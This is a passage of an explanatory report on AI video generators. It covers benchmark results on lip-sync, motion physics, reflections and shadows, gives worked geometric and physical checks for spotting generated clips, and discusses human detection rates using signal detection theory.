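ByteDance's ratings give the most detailed picture of which sounds are still difficult. These are the scores for synchronisation, from 1 to 5.

| | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 4.17 |
| Several people speaking Chinese | 2.93 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 3.86 |
| Singing and rap | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 4.14 |
| "Minority languages" | 2.97 | 2.53 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
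| Chinese dialects and accents | 3.14 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 3.64 |
| Spatial scenes | 3.14 | 2.43 | 1.67 | 3.86 |

The decimals in the scores suggest that some categories, including singing, had only about seven clips per generator. If so, rating one clip a point higher would raise the score by 0.14, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance.

Lip and voice errors are best documented in conversations. ByteDance still lists lip-sync errors with several speakers among Seedance 2.0's faults, and all five generators in Yang and colleagues' test did worse on the harder prompts. The generator has to give each line to the right person, move that person's lips and keep everyone else's still. Signs of failure include a listener who mouths the speaker's words and a voice that jumps from one person to another.

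Results for singing are less consistent. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 scored higher for singing than for English speech, while Kling 3.0 scored lower. Long vowels may be easier to match than fast consonants, but the ratings combine singing with rap, which has many fast consonants.

The voice itself has more problems in less common languages and dialects. Seedance 2.0 scored 4.17 for audio quality in English, 3.82 in "minority languages" and 2.82 in Chinese dialects and accents. The other generators scored 2.41 or less for dialects. A local listener might notice a wrong accent that an outsider would miss.

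Room acoustics have received less attention. A voice in a tiled hall should echo and become duller when the speaker turns away. ByteDance's "spatial scenes" category comes closest to testing this, but its scores do not separate echo from the position or timing of a sound.

Emotional tone has no separate score either. Yang and colleagues included intense emotions in their harder prompts, together with noise and extra speakers, so the effect of emotion alone is unknown. They did find that clear speech doesn't guarantee a natural voice. Wan 2.6 was the most accurate at saying the requested words, but its voices were the easiest for software to recognise as synthetic, while Sora 2's voices were the hardest.

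It is also unclear how much these cues help ordinary viewers, because most studies of whether people can spot generated clips, including DF26 (2026), mute the sound. Participants could not hear a flat voice or missing echo that might give a clip away, or a convincing voice that might make them believe it.

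## Does motion in AI video obey physics?

Motion in AI video often looks right without obeying physics. Generators handle everyday movement, such as a person walking, fairly well, but they frequently make mistakes when things collide, pour, bend or break. Researchers use the term "physical plausibility" for how closely the motion and contact in a clip match what could happen in the real world.

For *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) collected 2,486 real videos that each show a physical process clearly. They gave each video's first frame and a caption to five generators: Wan 2.2, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3, Sora 2 and the fast version of Veo 3.1. People found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the generated third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones. The first-person clips imitate kitchen videos in which hands cut, pour and stir close to the camera, so contact is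 nearly constant. The researchers picked the scenes for their physics, so both rates would be lower for AI video in general.

### Contact and collisions

AI video generators break two basic physical rules: solid objects cannot pass through each other, and an object at rest stays at rest until something pushes it. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, October 2026), a test with clips of robots, describes a Wan 2.2 clip in which a robot hand passes through a tape dispenser and a HunyuanVideo 1.5 clip in which a glass moves with nothing touching it.

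Collisions are hard to imitate because the outcome depends on things the picture shows only indirectly, such as weight and the exact moment of contact. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in ten-second clips. Its software tracks the objects, estimates quantities such as position, size and speed, and checks them against physical laws. For properties that are hard to measure, such as melting, an AI model gives the score instead. These are the average scores, out of 100, for six generators working from text.

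| What the software checks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 74 |
| Steady movement, and objects that persist | 53 |
| Shape, size and position | 49 |
| Materials, including how they bend, melt or catch light | 28 |
| Forces, momentum and energy | 24 |

A score of 24 does not mean that 24% of clips were correct. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and their main results include no real footage for comparison. The physics scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings (rank correlation 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

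### Liquids and lasting changes

A liquid has no fixed outline for a generator to copy, and its shape can change in every frame while its volume stays the same. Viewers can't spot a wrong volume in a single frame, because a half-full glass looks as normal as a full one. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows a typical error in which water pours into a container but the level does not rise. The rim of one vessel also passes through the other.

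Cloth, dough and noodles cause similar problems because they change shape with every touch. Long, thin strands also cross and hide one another, as fingers do.

Some changes should also be permanent, such as a plate breaking or a bite being taken from an apple. The generator has to keep the new state for the rest of the clip, although the old state would look equally natural in any one frame. In November 2026, 魏琳华, a writer for the Chinese technology outlet 光锥智能, gave four recent generators the same prompts and reported errors of this kind in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了* (2026). In a fight scene from Kling 4.0, white-lensed glasses broke into black pieces. In a clip from Wan 3.0, a watermelon's flesh was white at first but red when it landed on a man's head.

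Comparing the start and end of a clip can reveal errors in physics. After someone drinks, the glass should contain less, and the pieces of a broken object should be the same colour as the original and add up to the same amount of material.

### Objects that vanish or multiply

In uncut camera footage, an object can leave the picture only by crossing the edge of the frame or going behind something. Software by Milkey and colleagues applies this rule by tracking points on objects and counting those that disappear away from the frame's edge. This count was often among the best predictors of which clips people would find faulty.

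Models seem to lose or alter small props easily in busy scenes. In the same fight scene, a slap sends the glasses flying, and in Vidu Q4 Preview's version they gain an extra arm in mid-air. Another task supplied pictures of people and props for a quarrel at a fruit stall. Seedance 2.5 left out a motor scooter and made a U-shaped magnet round, while Kling 4.0 changed the number on a set of scales and made their base green. Only someone who had seen the reference pictures would notice most of these changes, but anyone who pauses the clip can see the extra arm on the glasses.

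### Timing a falling ball

Gravity allows a check with numbers. If air resistance is negligible, an object that falls from rest through a height h lands after

t = √(2h/g)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a height of one metre, t is √(2/9.81), or about 0.45 seconds. At 24 frames a second, the ball should therefore land after about 11 frames. It should also speed up on the way.

| Frames after release | Time (seconds) | Distance fallen |
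|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 3 cm |
| 4 | 0.17 | 14 cm |
| 6 | 0.25 | 31 cm |
| 8 | 0.33 | 55 cm |
| 10 | 0.42 | 85 cm |
| 11 | 0.46 | On the ground |

A falling ball covers only a quarter of the distance in the first half of its fall time, so a ball that falls at a constant speed is wrong even if it lands on time. A ball that takes 22 frames to land moves as if gravity were a quarter of its real strength, or as if the drop were four metres.

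The height does not have to be exact, because an estimate that is 20% too high makes the expected time only about 10% too long. The frame rate matters more, since at 30 frames a second the same fall takes 13 or 14 frames. Slow motion also makes a real ball look too light. The formula does not work for balloons, leaves or thrown objects.

Generators such as Wan 2.1 compress four frames together, so the whole fall fits into about three of these groups. With so few groups, the acceleration is hard to get right. Most viewers would not notice a difference of a few frames without stepping through the clip, but some errors are much larger. Wang and colleagues show a dolphin that hangs above the sea at a nearly constant height, and a woman who jumps from a cliff towards a river and stays in the air.

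### When the prompt contradicts the picture

A photograph does not show how heavy a box is or how thick the tea in a pot is. Milkey and colleagues tested whether video generators use such information when the prompt supplies it. They took 80 pictures from public collections of robot videos, each showing the moment before a robot handles an object or a liquid, and wrote a matching description and task for each. They then wrote 30 variants that kept the picture and task but described a property the scene did not appear to have, such as tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot. Ten variants changed the thickness of a liquid, eight the surface of something to wipe, seven the elasticity of an object and five the weight of an object.

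Four open generators made one clip of about five seconds for each of the 110 prompts. One attempt failed, which left 439 clips. Members of the research team rated each clip's physical plausibility on a four-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly breaks physics, for example because objects float, vanish or pass through each other |
| 2 | Mostly implausible, with one clear error or several smaller ones |
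| 3 | Mostly plausible, with only minor oddities |
| 4 | Physically realistic |

They separately recorded whether the robot completed the task. For the 30 variants, they also rated how well each clip reflected the stated property, from 1 to 4.

About three quarters of all the clips, 333 of 439, had at least one physical error, and two thirds of those had more than one kind. The next table compares the 30 variants with the original prompts for the same pictures. "Plausible" means a score of 3 or 4.

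| | Average score, original prompt | Average score, variant | Plausible variant clips | Plausible clips that ignored the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI 4.5B Distill | 3.33 | 3.10 | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2.62 | 2.24 | 13 of 29 | 5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2.20 | 2.07 | 8 of 30 | 6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.83 | 1.53 | 5 of 30 | 2 |

MAGI's lead is misleading because its robots often stood nearly still, which left them few chances to make errors such as pushing a hand through a cup. They completed only 7% of the tasks in the variants, compared with 72% for HunyuanVideo and 67% for Cosmos.

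Across the four generators, 34 of the 47 plausible clips did not show the stated property. Some of these clips never included an action that would have revealed it, and the rating scale does not separate them from clips that contradicted it. This probably explains many of the 21 from MAGI. Without MAGI, 13 of 26 plausible clips still did not show the property. For the molasses-like tea, all four generators produced a believable pour of ordinary tea.

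Of the 28 clips that did reflect the property, 15 were physically implausible for some other reason. In one, generated from a prompt describing the tape dispenser as extremely heavy, the dispenser stayed still but the robot's hand went through it. Only 13 of the 119 variant clips were both plausible and faithful to the prompt.

Plausibility scores averaged 0.28 points lower when an unexpected property was added. The score fell in 40 pairs of clips and rose in 26. If the property made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8.5% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is weak.

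The study also had only one rating per clip, so nobody can tell how far raters would have agreed, and it used the small, 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. The results do not carry over to Seedance 2.5 or Kling 4.0, but they suggest that the generators tested rely more on what a scene looks like than on what the prompt says about its physics. This makes little difference to someone judging whether a clip is real, because they don't see the prompt. Tea that pours normally won't make them suspicious, even if the prompt described different physics.

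### Are newer generators better at physics?

Only scores from the same test can show whether generators have improved. Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about pictures and video) to recognise impossible events. They then used it to judge clips that seven generators had made from the same 50 prompts.

| | Clips judged plausible |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 86% |
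| Veo 3.1 | 72% |
| Wan 2.2, 14 billion parameters | 66% |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 66% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 62% |
| HunyuanVideo | 60% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 52% |

With 50 prompts, each clip is worth two percentage points. Sora 2's 14-point lead over Veo 3.1 is therefore a difference of seven clips. The large Wan 2.2 beat the large Wan 2.1 by four points, or two clips, which could easily be chance. The smallest model did surprisingly well, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the simpler actions in its clips, which left less to go wrong.

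The judge also makes mistakes. In a separate trial, it recognised 89.2% of plausible videos as plausible, but it also passed 24.4% of the implausible ones. If it made errors at the same rates here, the share of clips it passed, r, would depend on the true share of plausible clips, p, as follows:

r = 0.892p + 0.244(1 − p)

This would put the true share at about 95% for Sora 2 and 43% for CogVideoX 1.5, a wider gap than in the table. Sora 2 was also one of the five generators in Physion-Eval, where people found errors in most clips. The two results are compatible because Physion-Eval used harder scenes and human judges.

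Chen and colleagues' scores include some of the newest generators. These are results for clips made from text.

| | Following the prompt | Picture quality and smoothness | Movement and persistence | Forces, momentum and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |

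Wan 2.2 followed prompts better than Wan 2.1 and made better-looking clips, but scored slightly lower on both physics measures. Seedance 2.5 was far better than either at following prompts, yet its score for movement was almost the same as Wan 2.1's. It had a clearer lead in materials, with 47.2 against 16.4. With a starting picture, the score for forces, momentum and energy rose for three of the six generators and fell for the other three.

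ByteDance's own ratings show more progress. *Seedance 2.0* reports judges' scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how well clips followed prompts about physical phenomena. Seedance rose from 1.92 in version 1.5 to 3.31 in version 2.0, and Kling rose from 2.23 in version 2.6 to 2.77 in version 3.0. Sora 2 Pro scored 2.77 and Veo 3.1 scored 2.33. For "physical feedback", Seedance rose from 2.46 to 3.62 and Kling only from 3.08 to 3.23. ByteDance has an interest in showing that Seedance improved, but much less in showing that Kling did.

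A newer model can even do worse than an older one. In *PhysInOne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulation software to create 153,810 scenes that obey physical laws, covering 71 kinds of event such as swinging, floating and bouncing. They gave three generators the starting frames of some scenes, and 34 people ranked 801 of the resulting clips. After seeing the simulated original, the rankers judged whether objects followed a similar path, moved smoothly, kept their shape and identity, and did not vanish or multiply. They also judged whether the motion fitted the prompt.

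A higher score means a better average rank among ten versions of the generators. Stable Video Diffusion, from 2023, scored 6.09, CogVideoX 1.5 scored 2.98 and the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 scored 2.26. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why the older model scored higher. Its videos may have contained less movement, as MAGI's did, but the rankings are not enough to confirm this.

The other seven versions had extra training on 83,650 of the simulated videos. Full retraining raised Wan 2.2's score from 2.26 to 5.95, so a lack of suitable examples was probably part of its problem. Full retraining made no difference to Stable Video Diffusion, and a lighter form of training did not help CogVideoX. The test clips came from the same kind of simulation as the training clips, so Wan's gain may not extend to scenes that look like camera footage.

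Zhou and colleagues also propose an automatic score that compares the pattern of movement in a clip with that in the simulated original, ignoring where and when the movement starts. They write that the score agrees closely with human judgement, but across the ten versions the correlation works out at only about 0.5. CogVideoX scored higher than Stable Video Diffusion, although people ranked it far lower.

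### Spaghetti and Newton's cradle

None of these tests covers Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview or Wan 3.0. The November comparison by 魏琳华 covers all three, as well as Seedance 2.5, but the writer judged a handful of clips by eye, without a scoring scale or independent raters. The tasks also included acting, a nine-step dance and a flame that moves around a face in a dark room. Most prompts described 15 seconds of action in stages.

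One prompt described a woman who winds spaghetti around a fork, lifts it, eats it and pulls out an empty fork. None of the four generators showed the winding convincingly. In the Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 clips, the fork turned in pasta that already had its final shape. Kling 4.0 skipped the winding, though the woman's movements were natural and the noodles on the fork looked normal. In the Vidu clip, the noodles didn't wind around the fork on the plate but were suddenly coiled when it came up.

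Spaghetti became a popular test of AI video because of a 2023 clip of a generated Will Smith eating it. His face was distorted, he grabbed the noodles with his hands and gulped them down, and the pasta writhed by itself. The clip was obviously fake. In the best of the 2026 clips, the person and the meal look normal. The remaining error is that the fork does not quite turn, which a viewer might miss unless they were watching for it.

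The writer also asked for a Newton's cradle, a row of five steel balls on strings. When the first ball strikes the row, the last one should swing out while the three in the middle stay almost still. Two of the four generators failed. In the Vidu clip, two balls overlapped, and after five seconds of normal movement the balls flew about at random. In the Wan 3.0 clip, the balls moved slowly and flew about from the start. Kling 4.0 did best, with nearly realistic speed and no visible errors. Seedance 2.5 got the sequence broadly right but made the balls move too slowly.

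Viewers can check the speed of a Newton's cradle the same way as a fall. A full swing of a pendulum with length L takes about 2π√(L/g), and an end ball makes half a swing between impacts. If the balls hang 15 centimetres below their supports, they should click about every 0.39 seconds, or nine frames.

Several models got force or contact wrong in the fight and dance clips. In the fight, Vidu's punches lacked power, and Wan 3.0 turned a slap into a punch and made the victim recoil jerkily. The flying glasses moved unnaturally in Kling's and Wan's clips. Seedance did the slap better, with a convincing ripple in the cheek. In the dance, Seedance linked all nine steps smoothly, while Kling left one out and showed a toy gun floating as the dancer drew it from his jacket.

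The comparison used so few clips that another attempt could have changed the order. Kling 4.0 did best on the cradle and Seedance 2.5 on the slap, so the results don't support a general ranking for physics. But some of the newest generators still made such errors in November 2026.

### Why convincing clips can have poor physics scores

Researchers choose scenes where the physics is visible and difficult. Zhang and colleagues selected videos of clear physical processes, Wang and colleagues selected prompts with physical interactions, and every task in PhysicsLENS has a robot handling something. Robots or similar machines appear in 30% of Chen and colleagues' prompts. Most of the generators scored lower on the prompts with robots, hidden objects, clutter or a moving camera than on the rest.

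A person talking to the camera for five seconds may touch nothing. A dog crossing a lawn touches the ground only with its paws, which the grass may hide. Such scenes are also common in training data, so a generator can reproduce the usual movement without calculating any forces. None of these tests gives a separate error rate for talking people or walking animals, so this explanation is an inference, but the good scores for nearly motionless robots and simple actions support it.

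The tests also show that a model can be good at appearance and worse at physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each prompt into questions about objects, actions and physics. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. A viewer who checks only whether the objects look right will find little wrong with either model's videos.

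*RigidBench* (2026) tested how eight image-to-video generators move solid objects, and found opposite rankings for following the correct paths and for matching the frames of the reference videos. The two versions of Seedance 2.0 followed the correct paths most closely, but their frames matched least. Wan 2.2 matched the frames best but did worse on movement. Viewers have no reference video to compare with, so a slightly wrong path may not bother them if the picture looks natural.

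Physical errors can also be brief. A hand may pass through the edge of a cup for three or four frames, about a sixth of a second, in a clip that is otherwise fine. Checking for such errors is most useful in clips of a crash, a spill, a fight or a meal, because these scenes involve contact. It is much less useful for a speech or an interview.

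## Are reflections and shadows still wrong?

Generators still get some reflections and shadows wrong, although the best ones did far better than the rest in late 2026 tests with light beams. Viewers often miss small errors, even in a still picture when someone points out the suspicious object. Unlike spills and collisions, reflections and shadows appear in clips where nobody touches anything, and viewers can check some of them by drawing straight lines on a paused frame.

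### Lines through a mirror

An object's reflection in a flat mirror appears as far behind the glass as the object is in front of it. A line from a point on the object to the same point on its reflection crosses the mirror at a right angle, so all such lines are parallel in the room. In a picture, parallel lines that run into the distance converge, as railway tracks do, so these lines should all meet at one vanishing point. *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent reflections* (O'Brien and Farid, 2012) used this geometry to find doctored photographs.

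This example uses a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels. Coordinates are in pixels, measured first from the left edge and then from the top.

| Point on the object | Same point in the mirror | Height of the line 1000 pixels from the left |
|---|---|---|
| (200, 100) | (600, 200) | 100 + 800 × 100/400 = 300 |
| (200, 500) | (600, 400) | 500 − 800 × 100/400 = 300 |
| (400, 300) | (700, 300) | 300 |

All three lines meet at (1000, 300). If the last reflection were at (700, 330) instead, its line would pass through (1000, 360) and miss the vanishing point by 60 pixels. The miss is twice the 30-pixel error in the reflection because the vanishing point is twice as far from the object as the reflection is. The test needs at least three pairs, since any two non-parallel lines meet somewhere.

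The camera's own reflection also belongs at the vanishing point, so the camera or phone should be visible there if the mirror covers that spot and nothing blocks the view. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019), in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, describe a doctored mirror selfie that was passed off as a picture of one of the attackers after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The original showed an innocent man facing the mirror straight on and holding an iPad. The forger replaced the iPad with a Qur'an, which left no camera in the reflection.

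Calm water is a horizontal mirror, so when the camera is level, each reflection should appear directly below its object. Ripples mostly stretch a reflection up and down.

### Lines through a shadow

Light travels in straight lines, so a line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light. In the picture, all these lines should meet where the lamp or sun appears, or would appear if the frame were larger. If the light is behind the camera, they meet at a point on the side the shadows fall towards.

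Matching a point on an object to its shadow is often difficult. The top of a lamppost is easy to find in its shadow, but a fold in a coat is not. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) describes a method that gives a doubtful match a range of possible directions instead of one line. Software then checks whether any single position of the light fits all the ranges. If no position fits, that is evidence of tampering. If one does, the shadows are physically possible, but the picture may still be fake.

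Shadow lengths offer another check. In sunlight, the shadows of upright objects on level ground are proportional to their heights. If a man 1.8 metres tall has a shadow of 2.7 metres, a child of 1.2 metres should have one of 1.8 metres. These are lengths on the ground, since perspective makes distant shadows look shorter on screen. Near a lamp, the distance matters too. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQ2QBench*, a physics test for video generators, use the rule

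s = d·H / (L − H)

where s is the length of the shadow, H the height of the object, L the height of the lamp and d the distance between the object and the spot below the lamp. A one-metre post two metres from a three-metre lamp has a one-metre shadow, and at four metres the shadow is twice as long. The shadow of someone walking away from a street lamp should therefore keep growing.

Shadows can also contradict the story that comes with a picture. Nightingale and colleagues mention a couple whose photographs from the summit of Everest were time-stamped 6.25 a.m., although the shadows suggested a time closer to noon. Nepal's government concluded that the photographs were faked and banned the couple from mountaineering there for ten years.

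### How well do people spot these errors?

Nightingale and colleagues showed 102 people computer-generated pictures of city streets, half of them with one wrong shadow. The researchers highlighted the lamppost whose shadow people had to judge, explained that there was only one light source, and set no time limit. People judged 61% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the wrong ones. Another group, who could scroll through eleven versions of a shadow, chose the right one 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

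Three further experiments tested reflections of a street sign in a glass shopfront. The researchers varied the size of the error and the position of the vanishing point.

| Typical error in the direction of the line | Distance from picture centre to vanishing point | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1,386 pixels | 50% |
| 2.4° | 660 pixels | 62% |
| 3.5° | 660 pixels | 73% |

People do notice large errors. Nightingale and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo in which viewers were almost always right when shadows ran in opposite directions, but close to chance when the errors were subtle.

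One possible explanation is that we recognise objects in all kinds of light by paying little attention to their shadows. In another experiment, people took longer to notice a changed shadow than a changed object, even when the new shadow altered the meaning of the scene.

All these pictures were stills, and a generator may make larger errors than the ones the researchers introduced. But someone scrolling past a clip has only a few seconds to look, and no object is highlighted for them to check.

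### Mirrors and glass

A mirror shows the scene from what *Fill My Mirror* (2026) calls "a virtual viewpoint". If a woman stands with her back to the camera and looks into a mirror, the generator has to draw a face that appears nowhere else in the frame and make it move consistently with the back of her head. A different face or a slightly wrong angle can look normal by itself, just as a sixth finger can look like a normal finger.

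Early errors in reflections could be obvious. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide to still pictures, shows a man in short sleeves whose reflection has long ones, and a puddle that reflects a creature with three legs. *MirrorVerse* (2025) found that the image generator Adobe Firefly still put reflections in the wrong place when several objects stood in front of a mirror.

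*MirrorWorld* (Zhao, Warren and colleagues, 2026) tested video models by blanking out the mirrors in 100 short real clips and having several models fill them in. VACE, an editing model based on Wan 2.1, put two framed pictures in a mirror where there should have been one, and showed clothes that could not have been visible from that angle. Even after VACE was trained on other mirror clips, about 27% of the kinds of object it put in mirrors appeared neither in the real reflection nor elsewhere in the scene. Further training to link the mirror with the room lowered this only to 26%.

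Software identified the objects, so some of these errors may be the software's mistakes. The task is also harder than ordinary generation, because a generator that makes the whole scene can use an easy angle or leave out the mirror.

Glass is difficult to generate because it both reflects and bends light. *Geometry Forcing* (2025), which describes a method for keeping generated scenes consistent, includes a failed clip in which a glass table repeatedly disappears and reappears. In still images, *Refracting Reality* (2025) found that versions of the generator FLUX failed to show light bending correctly through transparent objects with complicated shapes.

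### Tests with light beams

Angles can be measured in laboratory-style scenes. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight generators a starting picture and a description of each experiment, and made four clips per task. Software measured the clips and scored them out of 100. A clip scores close to zero if the required beam never appears.

| | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan 2.2 (14 billion) | VBVR-Wan2.2 | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
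|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 96 | 50 | 0 | 96 | 25 |
| Refraction (bending of light) | 66 | 66 | 58 | 66 | 15 |
| Refraction and reflection together | 9 | 32 | 15 | 23 | 40 |
| Projection lines that should meet at one point | 67 | 46 | 32 | 70 | 7 |

The last row appears to be the shadow test. VBVR-Wan2.2 is Wan 2.2 with extra training, so ordinary Wan 2.2 probably scored zero because it lacked suitable training examples, not because its design limits it. Seedance 2.5 did almost perfectly on reflection but got only 9 points when a scene combined reflection with refraction. With four clips per task, a few failures can change a score a lot.

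Cui and colleagues made pairs of clips in which only the incoming beam differed, and checked whether the outgoing beam changed correctly. Seedance 2.5 scored 0.50 out of 1 and MiniMax H3 scored 0.40, while none of the six open generators scored more than 0.01. The average was 0.12, the lowest of the six areas of physics tested. Heat and electromagnetism both averaged 0.73, perhaps because a moving needle or piston is easier to draw than a changing beam.

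Viewers' ratings of optics are much more favourable than these test results. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), people rated the physics of clips from eight generators on a scale from 1 to 5. Optics had the highest average, 3.24, followed by fluids at 3.08 and solid objects at 2.79. Veo 3.1 scored highest for optics, at 3.69. The large Wan 2.2 model was close behind at 3.55, although it scored 0 for reflection in Gao and colleagues' test and 0.01 for changing beams in Cui and colleagues'.

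Part of this difference comes from the scenes, since Lin and colleagues used everyday situations instead of experiments with beams. But people are also poor at judging reflections, so a good rating is weak evidence that the geometry was right. AI judges are not a reliable substitute. In one Veo 3.1 clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, people rated the reflection 4.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 1 because the reflected spout supposedly pointed the wrong way.

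Puddles and lakes have no separate score in any of these tests, and none of them covers Kling 4.0 or Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

### A lighter in a dark room

Moving light is hard for a generator because every shadow has to change as the light moves. In the November comparison that included the Newton's cradle, 魏琳华 asked for a clip of a man in a dark room, lit only by a lighter. He moves the flame from one cheek past his nose to the other, lowers it under his chin and blows it out. The shadows of his nose and glasses should move across his face in the opposite direction to the flame, and his eye sockets and forehead should go dark when it is below his chin.

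Seedance 2.5 did best. Its shadows looked mostly realistic as the flame crossed the face, and the change to light from below was natural. Kling 4.0 also did well at first, but when the lighter moved under the chin, the light on the head changed about a second late. The lighting became muddled again when the flame went out.

When a flame flickers in camera footage, the light on a nearby face changes in the same frame, because light crosses a face in about a billionth of a second. If the face changes a second late, the delay is about 24 frames, and a viewer can find it by stepping through the clip, without drawing any lines on the image. The same check works for a torch, a passing car or a lamp being switched on.

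### When the line test works

Many short clips contain no reflection or shadow clear enough to check. A person talking in soft indoor light, for example, may have no mirror behind them and no shadow with a clear edge. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of generated worlds that users can explore, counts a shadow only if it has a recognisable outline and a clear boundary, which rules out vague dark patches. The same standard makes sense for checking a clip by eye.

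The reflection test needs a flat mirror, which rules out car doors, spoons and most sunglasses. For shadows, Farid (2015) warns in *Photo Forensics* that the result is only as accurate as the lines, and that the simple test assumes one light. That assumption is reasonable in sunshine, but a room with three lamps can have three sets of shadows, each with its own meeting point.

In low-resolution video, a small error in marking a point can make a real clip look fake. If an object and its reflection are 50 pixels apart and the vanishing point is 1,000 pixels from the object, marking the reflected point two pixels off moves the line by 40 pixels at the vanishing point. Points visible from both sides, such as the top of a bottle, work better because the mirror often shows the back of an object while the camera shows the front.

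If the camera and mirror stay still, the vanishing point does too, so a video of a person walking past the mirror gives more to check than a photograph: every frame adds new pairs of points, each made up of a point on the person and its reflection. Later frames are better to check, because an image-to-video clip may start from a real photograph in which every reflection and shadow is correct.

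## How often can people tell a short generated clip from a real one?

People usually do somewhat better than guessing. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, viewers judged between 51% and 78% of short clips correctly, while guessing would get 50%. The range is wide because the tests used different generators, scenes and real footage. Almost all of the tests played the clips without sound. Viewers also knew they had to judge whether each clip was real, which probably made them more suspicious than they are while scrolling through a feed.

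### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

Viewers can mistake a generated clip for a real one, or a real clip for a generated one. The hit rate is the share of generated clips that they call generated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that they call generated. Someone who calls every clip generated scores 100% on both rates but isn't telling the clips apart.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

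d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, a position on a bell curve. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1, and 16% to about −1.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises before applying it to language models. In this theory, each clip gives the viewer some evidence that it is generated, and the viewer answers "generated" when that evidence passes a personal threshold. Generated clips give more evidence on average than real ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

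For example, a trusting viewer might call 50% of generated clips and 16% of real ones generated, while a suspicious viewer might say the same of 84% of generated clips and 50% of real ones. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling the clips apart, but the trusting viewer needs more evidence before calling a clip generated. An unbiased viewer with a d′ of 1 would judge about 69% of an even mix of real and generated clips correctly, and one with a d′ of 2 about 84%.

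### Clips of people talking

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026), one of the most detailed recent tests, used 271 real clips of a single person talking to a camera, giving an official statement or sitting in a studio interview. An AI model described each clip, and seven generators made new clips from the descriptions. Three of the seven, all open, also made a second set from the first frames of the real clips.

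The viewers were volunteer students, mostly from technical universities. In each session they labelled 30 muted five-second clips as real or fake. They could replay each clip up to ten times, and nobody told them that half the clips were fake. The researchers recorded 232 sessions but not who took part, and they estimate from the timing that there were about 118 viewers.

Only ten of the 30 clips in a session came from DF26. The other 20 came from two deepfake collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, whose fakes are mainly face swaps and re-animated faces.

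| Collection | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 |

For DF26, the calculation is z(0.526) − z(0.240) = 0.065 + 0.706 = 0.77. The false-alarm rates are nearly the same in all three collections, so viewers did not simply become more trusting when they saw DF26 clips. They found fewer usable cues in the generated clips than in the altered footage.

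Viewers called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, more than twice the 24% rate for the real DF26 clips. If the generated clips had looked exactly like the real ones, the two rates would have been about equal. Shykula and colleagues therefore overstate the failure when they describe the 52.6% as barely above chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". A hit rate of 50% would be chance only for viewers who call half of all clips fake.

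Viewers were right 64.3% of the time, with real and generated clips weighted equally. With a d′ of 0.77, they would pick out the generated clip in about 71% of pairs if they saw one of each side by side.

The reported hit rate may be slightly too high. The paper's counts for individual generators add up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the reported rate. A hit rate of 51.1% would give a d′ of 0.73.

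The other clips in the session may also have affected the result. Viewers caught 97% of the fakes from one face-animation program, HyperReenact, and a clean generated clip may look more convincing after such crude fakes. Other altered clips were harder to spot, and viewers caught only 43.5% of face swaps from InSwapper and 45.3% of lip-sync deepfakes from LatentSync.

A d′ of 0.77 is still too low to be much help in everyday life. Suppose one in ten clips in someone's feed is generated, and they judge clips as well as these students did. Out of 1,000 clips, they would flag about 53 of the 100 generated ones, but also 216 of the 900 real ones. Only about one in five of the clips they flagged would be generated.

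### Which generators fooled viewers most?

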